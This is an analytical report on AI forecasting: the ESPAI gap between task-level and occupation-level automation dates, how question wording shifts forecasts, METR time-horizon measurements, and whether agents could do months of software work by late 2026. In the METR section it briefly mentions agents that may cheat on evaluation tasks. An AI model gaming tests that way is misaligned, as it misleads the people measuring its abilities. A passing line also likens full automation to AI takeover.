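In ESPAI's 2023 round, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. Respondents got one question or the other at random, so the gap almost certainly comes from the questions rather than from differences between respondents. Asking for probabilities instead of years made a smaller difference, moving the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the task milestone, by 17 years.

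Grace and colleagues defined the two milestones in nearly the same words. Unaided machines must work "better and more cheaply than human workers", at every task for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in every occupation for full automation of labor (FAOL). They told both groups of respondents to ignore anything at which humans have a built-in advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

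If anything, FAOL ought to come first. An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, no job has anything left in it that they can't do. The FAOL wording is also slightly easier to satisfy, because it requires only that such machines "could be built". Yet the gap appeared in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. A former AI Impacts employee set the dates side by side in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*:

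| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The FAOL dates are less reliable than they look. They moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, while the HLMI dates moved by one year and then 13. Respondents who gave probabilities were asked only about dates up to 50 years away, so for them any date after 2073 comes from the fitted curve. That curve also assumes that every respondent thinks FAOL will happen eventually.

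The gap doesn't depend on the curves, however. Adamczewski published the medians of the raw 2023 answers, in which it is just as plain:

| What respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

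The typical respondent asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) put a 10% chance twice as many years away as the typical respondent asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) put a 50% chance. Respondents in 2016 gave even later dates for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their median waits as 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

ESPAI also produced a third, indirect estimate by asking respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This mildly supports the earlier date, although human-level performance in one research area is a lower bar than doing every human task.

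### Why would jobs take so much longer than tasks?

Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition* that the gap made no sense, because machines could not outperform people at every task in 2047 and then take until 2116 to automate their jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the survey has enough data to test several explanations.

One is that the two groups imagined different futures. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group was free to allow for a war or some other disaster that stops AI research. But the numbers would require an extraordinary amount of gloom. Suppose that a disruption always prevents automation, that it is the only reason for the gap, and that its probability is *d*. The median chances of 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within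 50 then imply

$$0.5 \times (1 - d) = 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad d = 0.8$$

Medians from two groups need not fit this equation exactly. If anything, 80% is too low, because the chance of HLMI would be higher after 50 years than after 40. Few people can have thought a disaster was that likely. The former AI Impacts employee also doubts that most respondents read closely enough for the missing instruction to affect them.

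Careless reading is a more plausible cause of another misunderstanding. Respondents may have taken "full automation" to mean that companies have replaced their workers, despite the instruction about feasibility. Even specialists such as Sarma and colleagues have made this mistake. Their 2026 review of the forecasting literature described FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", the opposite of the question's instruction. Grace's team listed this reading among the possible causes in the 2024 preprint of the survey paper, partly because of what they had noticed while testing the questions.

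To explain the whole gap, though, adoption would have to lag by more than fifty years, with employers still hiring people to do work that machines did better and more cheaply. A commenter on the former employee's post argued that competition would prevent this. If a firm automated everyone except its chief executive, that person would slow the firm down, and a rival that had automated its chief executive too could drive it out of the market. The question also asks people to ignore advantages such as laws and customers' preferences, which might protect some jobs for a long time.

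The FAOL group's own answers also count against this explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, these respondents forecast when four occupations would become fully automatable, under the same definition and the same instruction. Adamczewski shows that the median respondent asked about 2043 gave retail salespeople a 50% chance, while the median for all occupations by that year was 2%. Someone who confused "automatable" with "automated" should have been cautious about retail salespeople too. The extreme dates appear only when the question covers every job, which suggests that respondents were thinking about the most difficult ones.

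Those might be jobs that involve skilled work with the hands. The preprint suggests that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. In that case the gap would measure how long robots are expected to lag behind software. But respondents in the FAOL group also named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. Life, physical and social science had 77, healthcare practitioners 56, management 49, and arts and media 39. Some healthcare and arts jobs are physical, but a group preoccupied with robots would hardly have put programmers and mathematicians at the top. (AI researchers may also have a high opinion of their own work, and the survey had just asked them about the job of AI researcher.)

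The commenter suggested that some respondents may have chosen a remote date to avoid admitting that AI could take over. In a fully automated economy, machines would make all the managerial and political decisions, which amounts to a takeover. However, those decisions are tasks too, so HLMI has the same implication. The explanation works only if people think of running a company when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

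Respondents may well have understood a task as something "bounded" and "self-contained", as a reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested. The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is similar. If so, a machine could do every task in a job without being able to do the job, because someone still has to decide which tasks need doing, notice when the instructions are wrong and take responsibility for the result. The two dates would then describe different events, and the gap between them would be only partly a framing effect.

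This possibility matters for questions about software agents because METR's tasks are bounded and self-contained, while an engineer's job is not. Similarly, ESPAI respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19 years, but they expected automating the occupation of AI researcher to take longer than any of the 39 tasks, the last of which was 27 years away. Some difference is reasonable, since researchers do more than write papers. Likewise, a question about whether an agent can "complete a three-month software project" would probably get an earlier date than one about whether it can "do a software engineer's job for three months".

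### The examples people have just read

The two groups also had different things in mind before the main question. Everyone in the FAOL group had just considered truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of the job that would take longest to automate. The HLMI group had seen four tasks drawn from the list of 39, such as folding laundry or winning at Angry Birds. Respondents expected all but six of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. If every task was equally likely to be chosen, about half the HLMI group saw none of those six.

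Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, predicts that this should matter. In their theory, people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

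$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where *s* stands for support. Listing the particular ways in which something could happen usually raises its total support, because people think of cases that the general description did not suggest.

Suppose a respondent considers whether all occupations will be automatable by 2060. "All of them will be" and "at least one won't be" each have a support of 4, so the respondent says 50%. Now suppose the survey first asks about surgeons, AI researchers and the hardest job the respondent can think of, which is judge. The respondent now thinks of "at least one won't be" as "surgeons, researchers, judges or some other job won't be", and its support rises to 12. The respondent has learned nothing about AI, but the answer falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 25%.

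These numbers are invented, but the mechanism fits ESPAI's results better than the other explanations do. It accounts for the sharp drop between one ordinary job and all jobs. It also accounts for the direction of the gap, because the FAOL group's examples were mostly reasons for doubt and the HLMI group's were mostly things machines would soon be able to do. Respondents who weren't sure what "every task" or "every occupation" covers may have treated the examples as typical, which would be a simpler process with the same effect.

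The combined forecast puts HLMI in 24 years, three years before machines can solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. That order is hard to explain if respondents thought through what "every task" includes. Few individuals can have contradicted themselves, since most of those who forecast HLMI hadn't seen the mathematics question. But the order is consistent with support theory, under which people tend to leave out hard cases they haven't been reminded of.

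ESPAI's existing data could test this directly, as the former AI Impacts employee pointed out. ESPAI assigned the tasks at random, so an analyst can compare HLMI respondents who saw difficult tasks with those who saw only easy ones. If the first group gave later dates for HLMI, the examples must have influenced them. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the examples made the forecasts better or worse. Thinking of surgeons and mathematicians may lead respondents to consider difficult work they had overlooked, or to give a few difficult cases too much weight.

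### What a question about software has to specify

ESPAI's experiment covered all human work, most of it very unlike programming, so its effect on a software milestone is a matter of inference. A 69-year gap is impossible when most forecasts fall within the next decade. What carries over is that experts fill in whatever a question leaves open. "When will AI agents do months of software engineering?" leaves a great deal open:

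| What the question could specify | An easier version | A harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Half of all projects | 19 projects out of 20 |
| Length | One work-month | Three work-months |
| How the result is judged | Automatic tests | The customer's judgment |
| Whose working time counts | A newcomer to the code | Someone who maintains it |
| Cost | Any amount | Less than an engineer's pay |
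| Human help | Regular feedback from a manager | None after the first instructions |
| Availability | A leading lab could build it | Anyone can buy it |

These choices differ from the choice between HLMI and FAOL because the easier and harder versions describe different achievements and should get different dates. If the question doesn't specify the version, two people with identical beliefs about AI can give dates years apart, and the survey will record this as disagreement about AI.

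The standard of success is probably the easiest part of a milestone's description to overlook. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI answers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. Models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and on more than 70% five quarters later. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

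METR's measurements imply weaker performance over the same period. If we extrapolate back from o3's horizon at the growth rate of the time, the best models of mid-2024 had 50% horizons of about half an hour, so they would have failed most 90-minute software tasks. Much of the difference must come from the type of work, since a text-based task may need only one good answer, while METR's agents have to make a program run. But Mertens and colleagues also set their bar at "minimally sufficient quality", and a mediocre memo is more likely to satisfy a person than a program with a bug is to pass a test suite.

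The definition of artificial general intelligence that the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's panelists in spring 2026 is at the other extreme. It requires a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, two decades after the date to which Mertens and colleagues extended their trend. The difference can't be attributed to the standard alone, because the experts were answering a survey and Mertens and colleagues were extrapolating. Still, the press could easily report both dates as forecasts of when AI will do office work.

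The institute's definition also has a cost limit, which few software questions have. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labor, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers. If an engineer costs $12,000 a month and an agent can do a month's project for $50,000, the agent meets the five-times limit but not the HLMI standard. If the price of the same work then halved every six months, the agent would meet the HLMI standard in just over a year. Developers could reach a milestone with no cost limit much earlier by running hundreds of copies of an agent and keeping the best result. That result would be impressive, but an employer couldn't use it to decide whether to change how they hire.

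Cost depends partly on how the work is checked. Good automatic tests make it easy to pick the one working program out of a hundred attempts, whereas without them someone has to read all hundred. Lifland, Jurkovic and two forecasters at FutureSearch estimated in 2025 that agents would need three to 18 months to go from month-long projects with clear instructions and tests to projects without them. That range is a reasonable guide to how much later the forecast date should be if the milestone leaves out clear instructions and tests, though it reflects only a few people's judgment.

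The effect of human help is harder to convert into months, because no time-horizon measurement includes such help. In the billing project, an agent that can ask the accountants about odd discounts has a much easier job than one that has to guess. But if the agent may ask anyone anything, an engineer could end up doing the difficult parts by answering its questions. A precise question might allow, say, two hours of human time a week.

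The date also depends on whether the agent only has to be feasible, as in ESPAI, or has to be commercially available, as in LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence. If companies hold back their best models, the gap between the two dates could grow.

### From one horizon to several dates

For some of these choices, the doubling formula shows how far the date should move. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026. One work-month, at 167 hours, is about 54 times as long:

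$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{3.1}\right) \approx 5.8 \text{ doublings}$$

If agents' 80% horizon doubles every four to seven months, it would reach one work-month in 23 to 40 months, between March 2028 and August 2029.

The next table shows how much a more demanding description of the milestone delays the forecast date. It assumes that a 50% horizon is five times as long as an 80% horizon, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. It also assumes that METR's logistic curve still holds at a 95% success rate, which nobody has confirmed.

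| Change in the description | Extra doublings | Delay at four to seven months each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success to 80% | 2.3 | 9–16 months |
| 80% success to 95% | 2.6 | 10–18 months |
| One work-month to three | 1.6 | 6–11 months |
| A newcomer's time to a maintainer's, if newcomers take twice as long | 1.0 | 4–7 months |

The last row takes into account that METR's horizons correspond to newcomers' working times. If a project takes a maintainer three months and a newcomer six, the agent needs a six-month horizon to do it. The factor of two is a guess.

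The differences in the rows add up. One expert might take "months of software engineering" to mean projects that would take a newcomer a month, with the agent completing half of them. The 50% horizon in April 2026 would have been about 15.5 hours, so this target was 3.4 doublings away and would arrive between June 2027 and April 2028. A second expert might have in mind projects that would take a maintainer three months, with the agent completing four out of five. That target was 8.3 doublings from the same starting point and would arrive between January 2029 and February 2031. The experts agree completely about how fast AI is improving, but their forecasts are between 20 months and almost three years apart, before either has considered cost, tests or human help.

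Progress may be faster than this. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised if Anthropic were now progressing anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If horizons now doubled every two months, AI agents would reach an 80% horizon of one work-month about a year after April 2026, and the two experts' dates would be ten months apart. A vague description therefore does less harm when progress is fast, at least for questions that depend only on task length and success rate.

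These calculations show how far a forecaster who extrapolates consistently should move the date. Most people answering a survey don't make such calculations. They may give nearly the same date for a one-month project as for a three-month one, or they may treat the three-month project as a different kind of work. Only an experiment that randomly assigns the wordings could show how the wording changes their answers.

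The AI Futures Project avoids some of these choices by describing milestones in terms of what a company would prefer. Its Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best human researchers and have no AI. The description doesn't need a task length or success rate, because a company making that choice would consider reliability, cost and supervision. But no company will ever face this exact choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would prefer. Forecasters also have to work out which abilities the AI would need, and they may change their minds, as Kokotajlo did about the horizon an Automated Coder requires.

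Forecasts based on such descriptions still depend on what the AI is supposed to replace. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, which replaces software engineers, was November 2027. For the Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029. "AI that can do an AI company's work" could describe either milestone, so someone who quotes one of these dates as Kokotajlo's forecast for it may not notice that the other is about a year away.

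### What question writers can do

The most informative remedy is to write several versions of a question and assign them to respondents at random, which is how researchers found the gap between HLMI and FAOL. This can also show that an answer changes little with wording. AI Impacts' FAQ describes three versions of a question about human extinction or a similar catastrophe, one of which asked only about the next hundred years. In 2023, the median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. Grace writes that ESPAI has kept all its versions in later rounds because early results showed how sensitive people were to wording.

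Each extra version of a question leaves fewer respondents per version. ESPAI has thousands of respondents and can divide them several times, but four versions of a software question would leave LEAP with about 85 experts for each and roughly double the uncertainty in each median. Multiple versions also make the results harder to report, because readers want one date and someone has to choose it. Grace (2022) admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the headline forecast of 37 years to HLMI "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers, which had been much later in the previous survey.

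Researchers can also test questions before sending them out, as Grace's team did by asking volunteers to take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. This costs little but takes patience, and it finds misunderstandings that the answers alone don't reveal. Finding a misunderstanding doesn't guarantee that researchers can prevent it. Grace and colleagues noticed in testing that people might read FAOL as requiring adoption, even though the question already told them not to.

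A precise resolution rule makes it possible to score a forecast and leaves respondents with fewer details to assume. For a software milestone, it could name the set of projects, the success rate, the cost limit and the people whose working time counts. But this detail makes the question longer. The former AI Impacts employee thought that a fuller definition of "task" might help, but expected that most people wouldn't read it carefully. Even a superforecaster misread LEAP's long question about the three scenarios.

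A precise question can also be too narrow to capture the ability it is meant to measure. A rule based on METR's task collection is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover work with customers or colleagues, and the collection has too few long tasks to measure a horizon of several months. For artificial general intelligence, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by combining exact criteria with its panel vote, but this meant panelists had to forecast each other's opinions as well as the technology.

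Comparison items are another way to find out what respondents have in mind. The former employee suggested asking some people about both HLMI and FAOL, to see whether a 69-year gap would still appear when the same person answered both questions. In a software survey, everyone could forecast when AI agents will be able to do projects of a day, a week, a month and three months. If someone's dates for the last two were the same, or 20 years apart, the researchers could ask why. But comparison items take up time, and earlier ones may influence answers to later ones, as the list of occupations may have done in ESPAI. Randomizing the order lets researchers measure that influence but doesn't remove it.

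Improving a question's wording also makes the answers harder to compare with earlier surveys. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers, replaced "every task" with machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. That is arguably a better description, because one obscure task can't delay the whole milestone. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that because of such changes, much of the 2019 data can't be compared directly with its own. AI Impacts kept its earlier wording, so it can track changes of opinion, but its software questions still don't say how long the work would take a person. A survey could ask both the old question and a better one for a round or two, if its respondents had the time.

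## Could agents already do months of software work by the end of 2026?

As of December 2026, whether agents can do months of software work depends on the wording of the question almost as much as the forecasts do. Agents have written software that would have taken people many months, at least where a program can check the result, but they fall far short of that on projects that call for judgment. METR considers its time horizon measurements unreliable above about 16 hours, or two working days, so they can't settle the question.

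### The latest measured horizons

METR first published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In early March, it corrected a statistical mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval is so wide partly because the test had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not solve, which left little room for a better model to score higher. Cotra reports that METR had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In a progress report for that month, METR (2026) called even its newly enlarged task collection "nearly saturated".

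In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 had no measured horizon at that point. METR cautions against treating the chart as a complete record of the best models, because METR has limited capacity to measure them. One measurement takes about a thousand test runs and at least a week or two, and people have to review the runs in which an agent may have cheated.

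METR assessed Anthropic's next models in other ways. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to the model's abilities, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. By September, METR (2026) was assessing Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

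METR has continued to update the chart, however. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

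Other benchmarks also provide a rough estimate for the models of late 2026. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons on METR's scale and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. If the 50% horizon is five to ten times as long, it was about 130 to 270 hours on that date. If it then doubled every four months, it would reach roughly 230 to 460 hours by early December. Two work-months are 333 hours, so the best agents may or may not have passed that mark on METR-style tasks. This estimate is based on benchmark scores rather than tests of agents on two-month tasks.

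### Why long horizons are so hard to measure

METR's enlarged collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. None is over 30 hours, as METR noted in its March 2026 study of modelling choices. Suppose that METR gives agents twenty tasks of 16 hours each, and that their success falls with task length as gradually as it does for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The logistic curve then predicts these results:

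| Agent's 50% horizon | Expected successes in 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 7 |
| 12 hours | 9 |
| 24 hours | 11 |
| 48 hours | 13 |
| 96 hours | 15 |
| 333 hours (two work-months) | 17 |

Each doubling of the horizon adds about two successes, and luck alone would often change the score by that much. Two faulty tasks could make an agent with a two-month horizon look like one with a 96-hour horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, similarly criticized METR's older collection because only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon significantly.

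The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Errors in the human times make matters worse, since METR has timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. In the March study, METR estimated that four out of five of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 64. The longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, since researchers overestimated some of them, and agents that solve them get too much credit.

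The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimates. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail even these. Such failures count heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR tested this by counting Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

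METR also tried other changes:

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors and leave out public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

The last figure is almost exactly 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects that the estimate drops without those tasks only because a few tasks can affect it a lot. Opus 4.6 did very well on the public RE-Bench tasks, which involve improving a program's performance, and it seems to be good at that kind of work in general. The correction for task lengths is also very uncertain, and METR could not rule out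 that the right reduction was zero, or 60%.

Other errors may make the measured horizons too low, since counting failed human attempts would raise them. ErnestScribbler also warned of a possible bias in who did which tasks. If METR's strongest people took on its hardest tasks, those tasks would seem to take less time than a typical professional needs, and the measured growth rate could be wrong too. Outsiders can't test for this bias without more data from METR.

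METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. In its January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) wrote that it had never precisely defined the kind of task it samples from, so different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

### Months of work that a program can check

Agents do much better on long projects when they can easily check their own work. The main evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt's spring 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering). For tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas, Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon of publicly available models at between a month and several years as of March 1. The estimate assumes that the agent can spend about as much money as it would cost to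 have a person do the same work.

To do this, the agent writes a set of tests, changes its program, runs the tests, and repeats until its budget runs out. If it makes a poor decision, a test fails and the agent tries something else. The project's length then matters less, because an agent that always notices and repairs its mistakes can keep going indefinitely. Greenblatt thinks each doubling of the horizon on such tasks has already become easier than the one before.

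Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, they matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was low quality in both. Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing guidance, then had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to continue when they stopped too early.

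So the agents did months of work without finishing either project. The human times are also one person's estimates, and nobody else can check them because Greenblatt did not disclose what the projects were. But other demonstrations support the general finding. Cotra lists projects that would have taken people many weeks or months: a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor) and a port of a giant game. None was perfect, but Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on work specified this precisely.

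Greenblatt found agents especially good at replicating existing software. This makes sense, because they can check their work against the original. An agent rebuilding a game, for example, can run both versions, compare what they do and correct the differences. METR and Epoch AI were preparing results on this skill when Greenblatt wrote, and Epoch AI now has a benchmark for it called MirrorCode.

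By the end of 2026, Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify tasks to reach years or even decades. At 90% success, Greenblatt expected a horizon of hours or days. These two forecasts sound contradictory, but a very flat success curve fits both. If an agent's 50% horizon is two work-years (4,000 hours) and its 90% horizon is 8 hours, the logistic formula gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln(4000/8)} \approx 0.35$$

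and a success rate of about 71% on projects of two work-months. This agent would complete seven in ten two-month projects and still fail one in ten jobs that take a day. Greenblatt's explanation is that some tasks are simply harder for AI than others, and this matters more than random failure. An employer who learned which kinds of project the agent can handle might get much better results than the average suggests.

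Greenblatt estimated that horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's collection, after earlier expecting them to be about four times as long. Multiplying the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 by 20 gives 240 hours, or nearly a month and a half of work. Greenblatt also considered a factor well over 100 plausible. Better scaffolds would close some of the gap, but Greenblatt thinks most of it comes from the tasks, because the METR tasks that its agents still fail are harder to check and to solve by gradual improvement.

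Training probably widens the gap further. Companies can automatically reward a model when its program passes a test, but they can't easily do the same for good judgment. When Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress had accelerated, it found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

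### Work that calls for judgment

Greenblatt's agents did much worse when they had to decide what was worth doing. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimized, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding promising ideas and at dividing their time between them, and they spent much of their time on small adjustments.

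METR found similar weaknesses in newer models. Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. METR judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks. By late September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

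These results are about research, which depends on new ideas more than most software projects do. But an engineer designing a large system also has to make decisions that can't be tested until much later.

OpenAI's agents can complete some tasks that would take a person days, but they still fail many that would take hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on and judged the results. Two months later, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours.

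Naam's ratios imply that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes, while the horizon at roughly even odds was two to four hours, more than ten times as long. So on real work, shortening a task does little to make an agent reliable, presumably because many failures come from unclear requests or missing information.

The 12-minute figure may also be low because some tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible for anyone, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will look very short. Greenblatt's comparison in the spring estimated a smaller gap, with horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies a half or a third as long as those on METR's collection. If horizons double every four months, even that gap would delay a forecast date by four to six months.

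A long project also has to remain useful after the agent has finished writing it. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) studied whether organizations could use agents to build software they now buy. They count the costs of writing the program, checking it, moving data into it, running it, maintaining it and dealing with its failures. Agents have clearly made programs cheaper to write, but their effect on the other costs is less certain. The paper cites a study in which AI coding tools sped up development at first but left the code permanently more complex, and a benchmark on which agents had trouble configuring and connecting the parts of large business systems.

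Passing tests doesn't guarantee that a program is correct, either. In another case that Malo and colleagues describe, AI-written physics software passed its numerical tests although one of its calculations was physically invalid, and the supervising physicist had to find the mistake. They also examined twelve applications that appeared in twelve days of public development, but these were early versions, and nobody had verified that they were complete or reliable. Still, in a survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents.

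The hypothetical billing project from the start of this report mixes both kinds of work. Most of the 160 hours of programming and the 60 hours of comparing totals would suit an agent well, because it could check its results against the old program's. But the agent can't learn from the old program whether a strange discount was promised to an important customer or was a mistake nobody noticed, and if it copies the discount, it will pass every test either way.

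### How long is a project that a team could split up?

An agent might finish a project of several months by completing many short tasks, even if it couldn't manage a single long task. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But in a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory screen. Most projects of many months may therefore be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

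If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on software projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding how the whole fits together. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more plans and records than people do, which could make up for some of what they don't remember.

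For this reason, a colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time that a large team of people would need. For example, 40 separate website features that take 50 hours each would take one person 2,000 hours, five times as long as a new billing system that takes 400 hours. But 40 engineers could finish the website features in 50 working hours, whereas even a large team might need 240 hours for the billing system, almost five times as long, because its later decisions depend on the earlier ones.

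Two months of team time is a much harder milestone than two work-months. Agents' most impressive long projects would probably count as shorter in team time, since a C compiler has many parts that different people could write at once. But team time is hard to measure, because nobody is likely to hire 40 engineers to time a benchmark task. METR already relies on estimates for most of its long tasks, and almost all team times would have to be estimates.

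### How the milestone would resolve today

The table compares six wordings of the milestone with public evidence up to early December 2026. All six are for projects of at least two work-months.

| Wording | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has done two work-months of useful work on one project | Yes | Greenblatt's agents did an estimated 3 to 12 months |
| Agents complete half of easy-to-verify projects | Probably yes | Greenblatt's estimate for March was a month to several years, and models have improved since |
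| METR's 50% horizon is at least 333 hours | Unclear | Long measurements are unreliable, and inferred values fall on both sides |
| Agents complete 90% of easy-to-verify projects | Probably no | Greenblatt expected hours or days at this success rate |
| Agents complete half of open-ended projects without help | No | OpenAI's agents fail about half of tasks lasting two to four hours |
| An agent can replace a software engineer for two months | No | None of the six models that Epoch AI tried met its standard for employees |

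The first result would be less certain if the wording ruled out human help, because Greenblatt gave the agents guidance and reminders. Requiring a finished product would also count against Greenblatt's two projects, and the answer would then depend on whether a compiler or browser with known faults counts as finished. The second result rests largely on one person's estimate for a kind of task that nobody has sampled systematically. It could become a "no" if most easy-to-verify projects suit agents less well than those chosen for demonstrations.

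The two clear "no" answers are less likely to be wrong, although they cover only models that outsiders have tested or companies have reported on. The wording about a software engineer's job is also the hardest to satisfy, since Epoch AI tested the models on its own staff's work, where success depends on more than code.

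## How have the forecasts fared?

No one can yet score a forecast of when agents will do months of software engineering, because METR's measurements become unreliable at about two working days. But forecasters have made many shorter-term predictions about benchmarks, time horizons and programming milestones, and enough of these have reached their target dates to compare with what happened.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of such predictions and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and sits on LEAP's panel, so the review includes Todd's own forecasts. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Those who overestimated progress were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they overestimated it only slightly.

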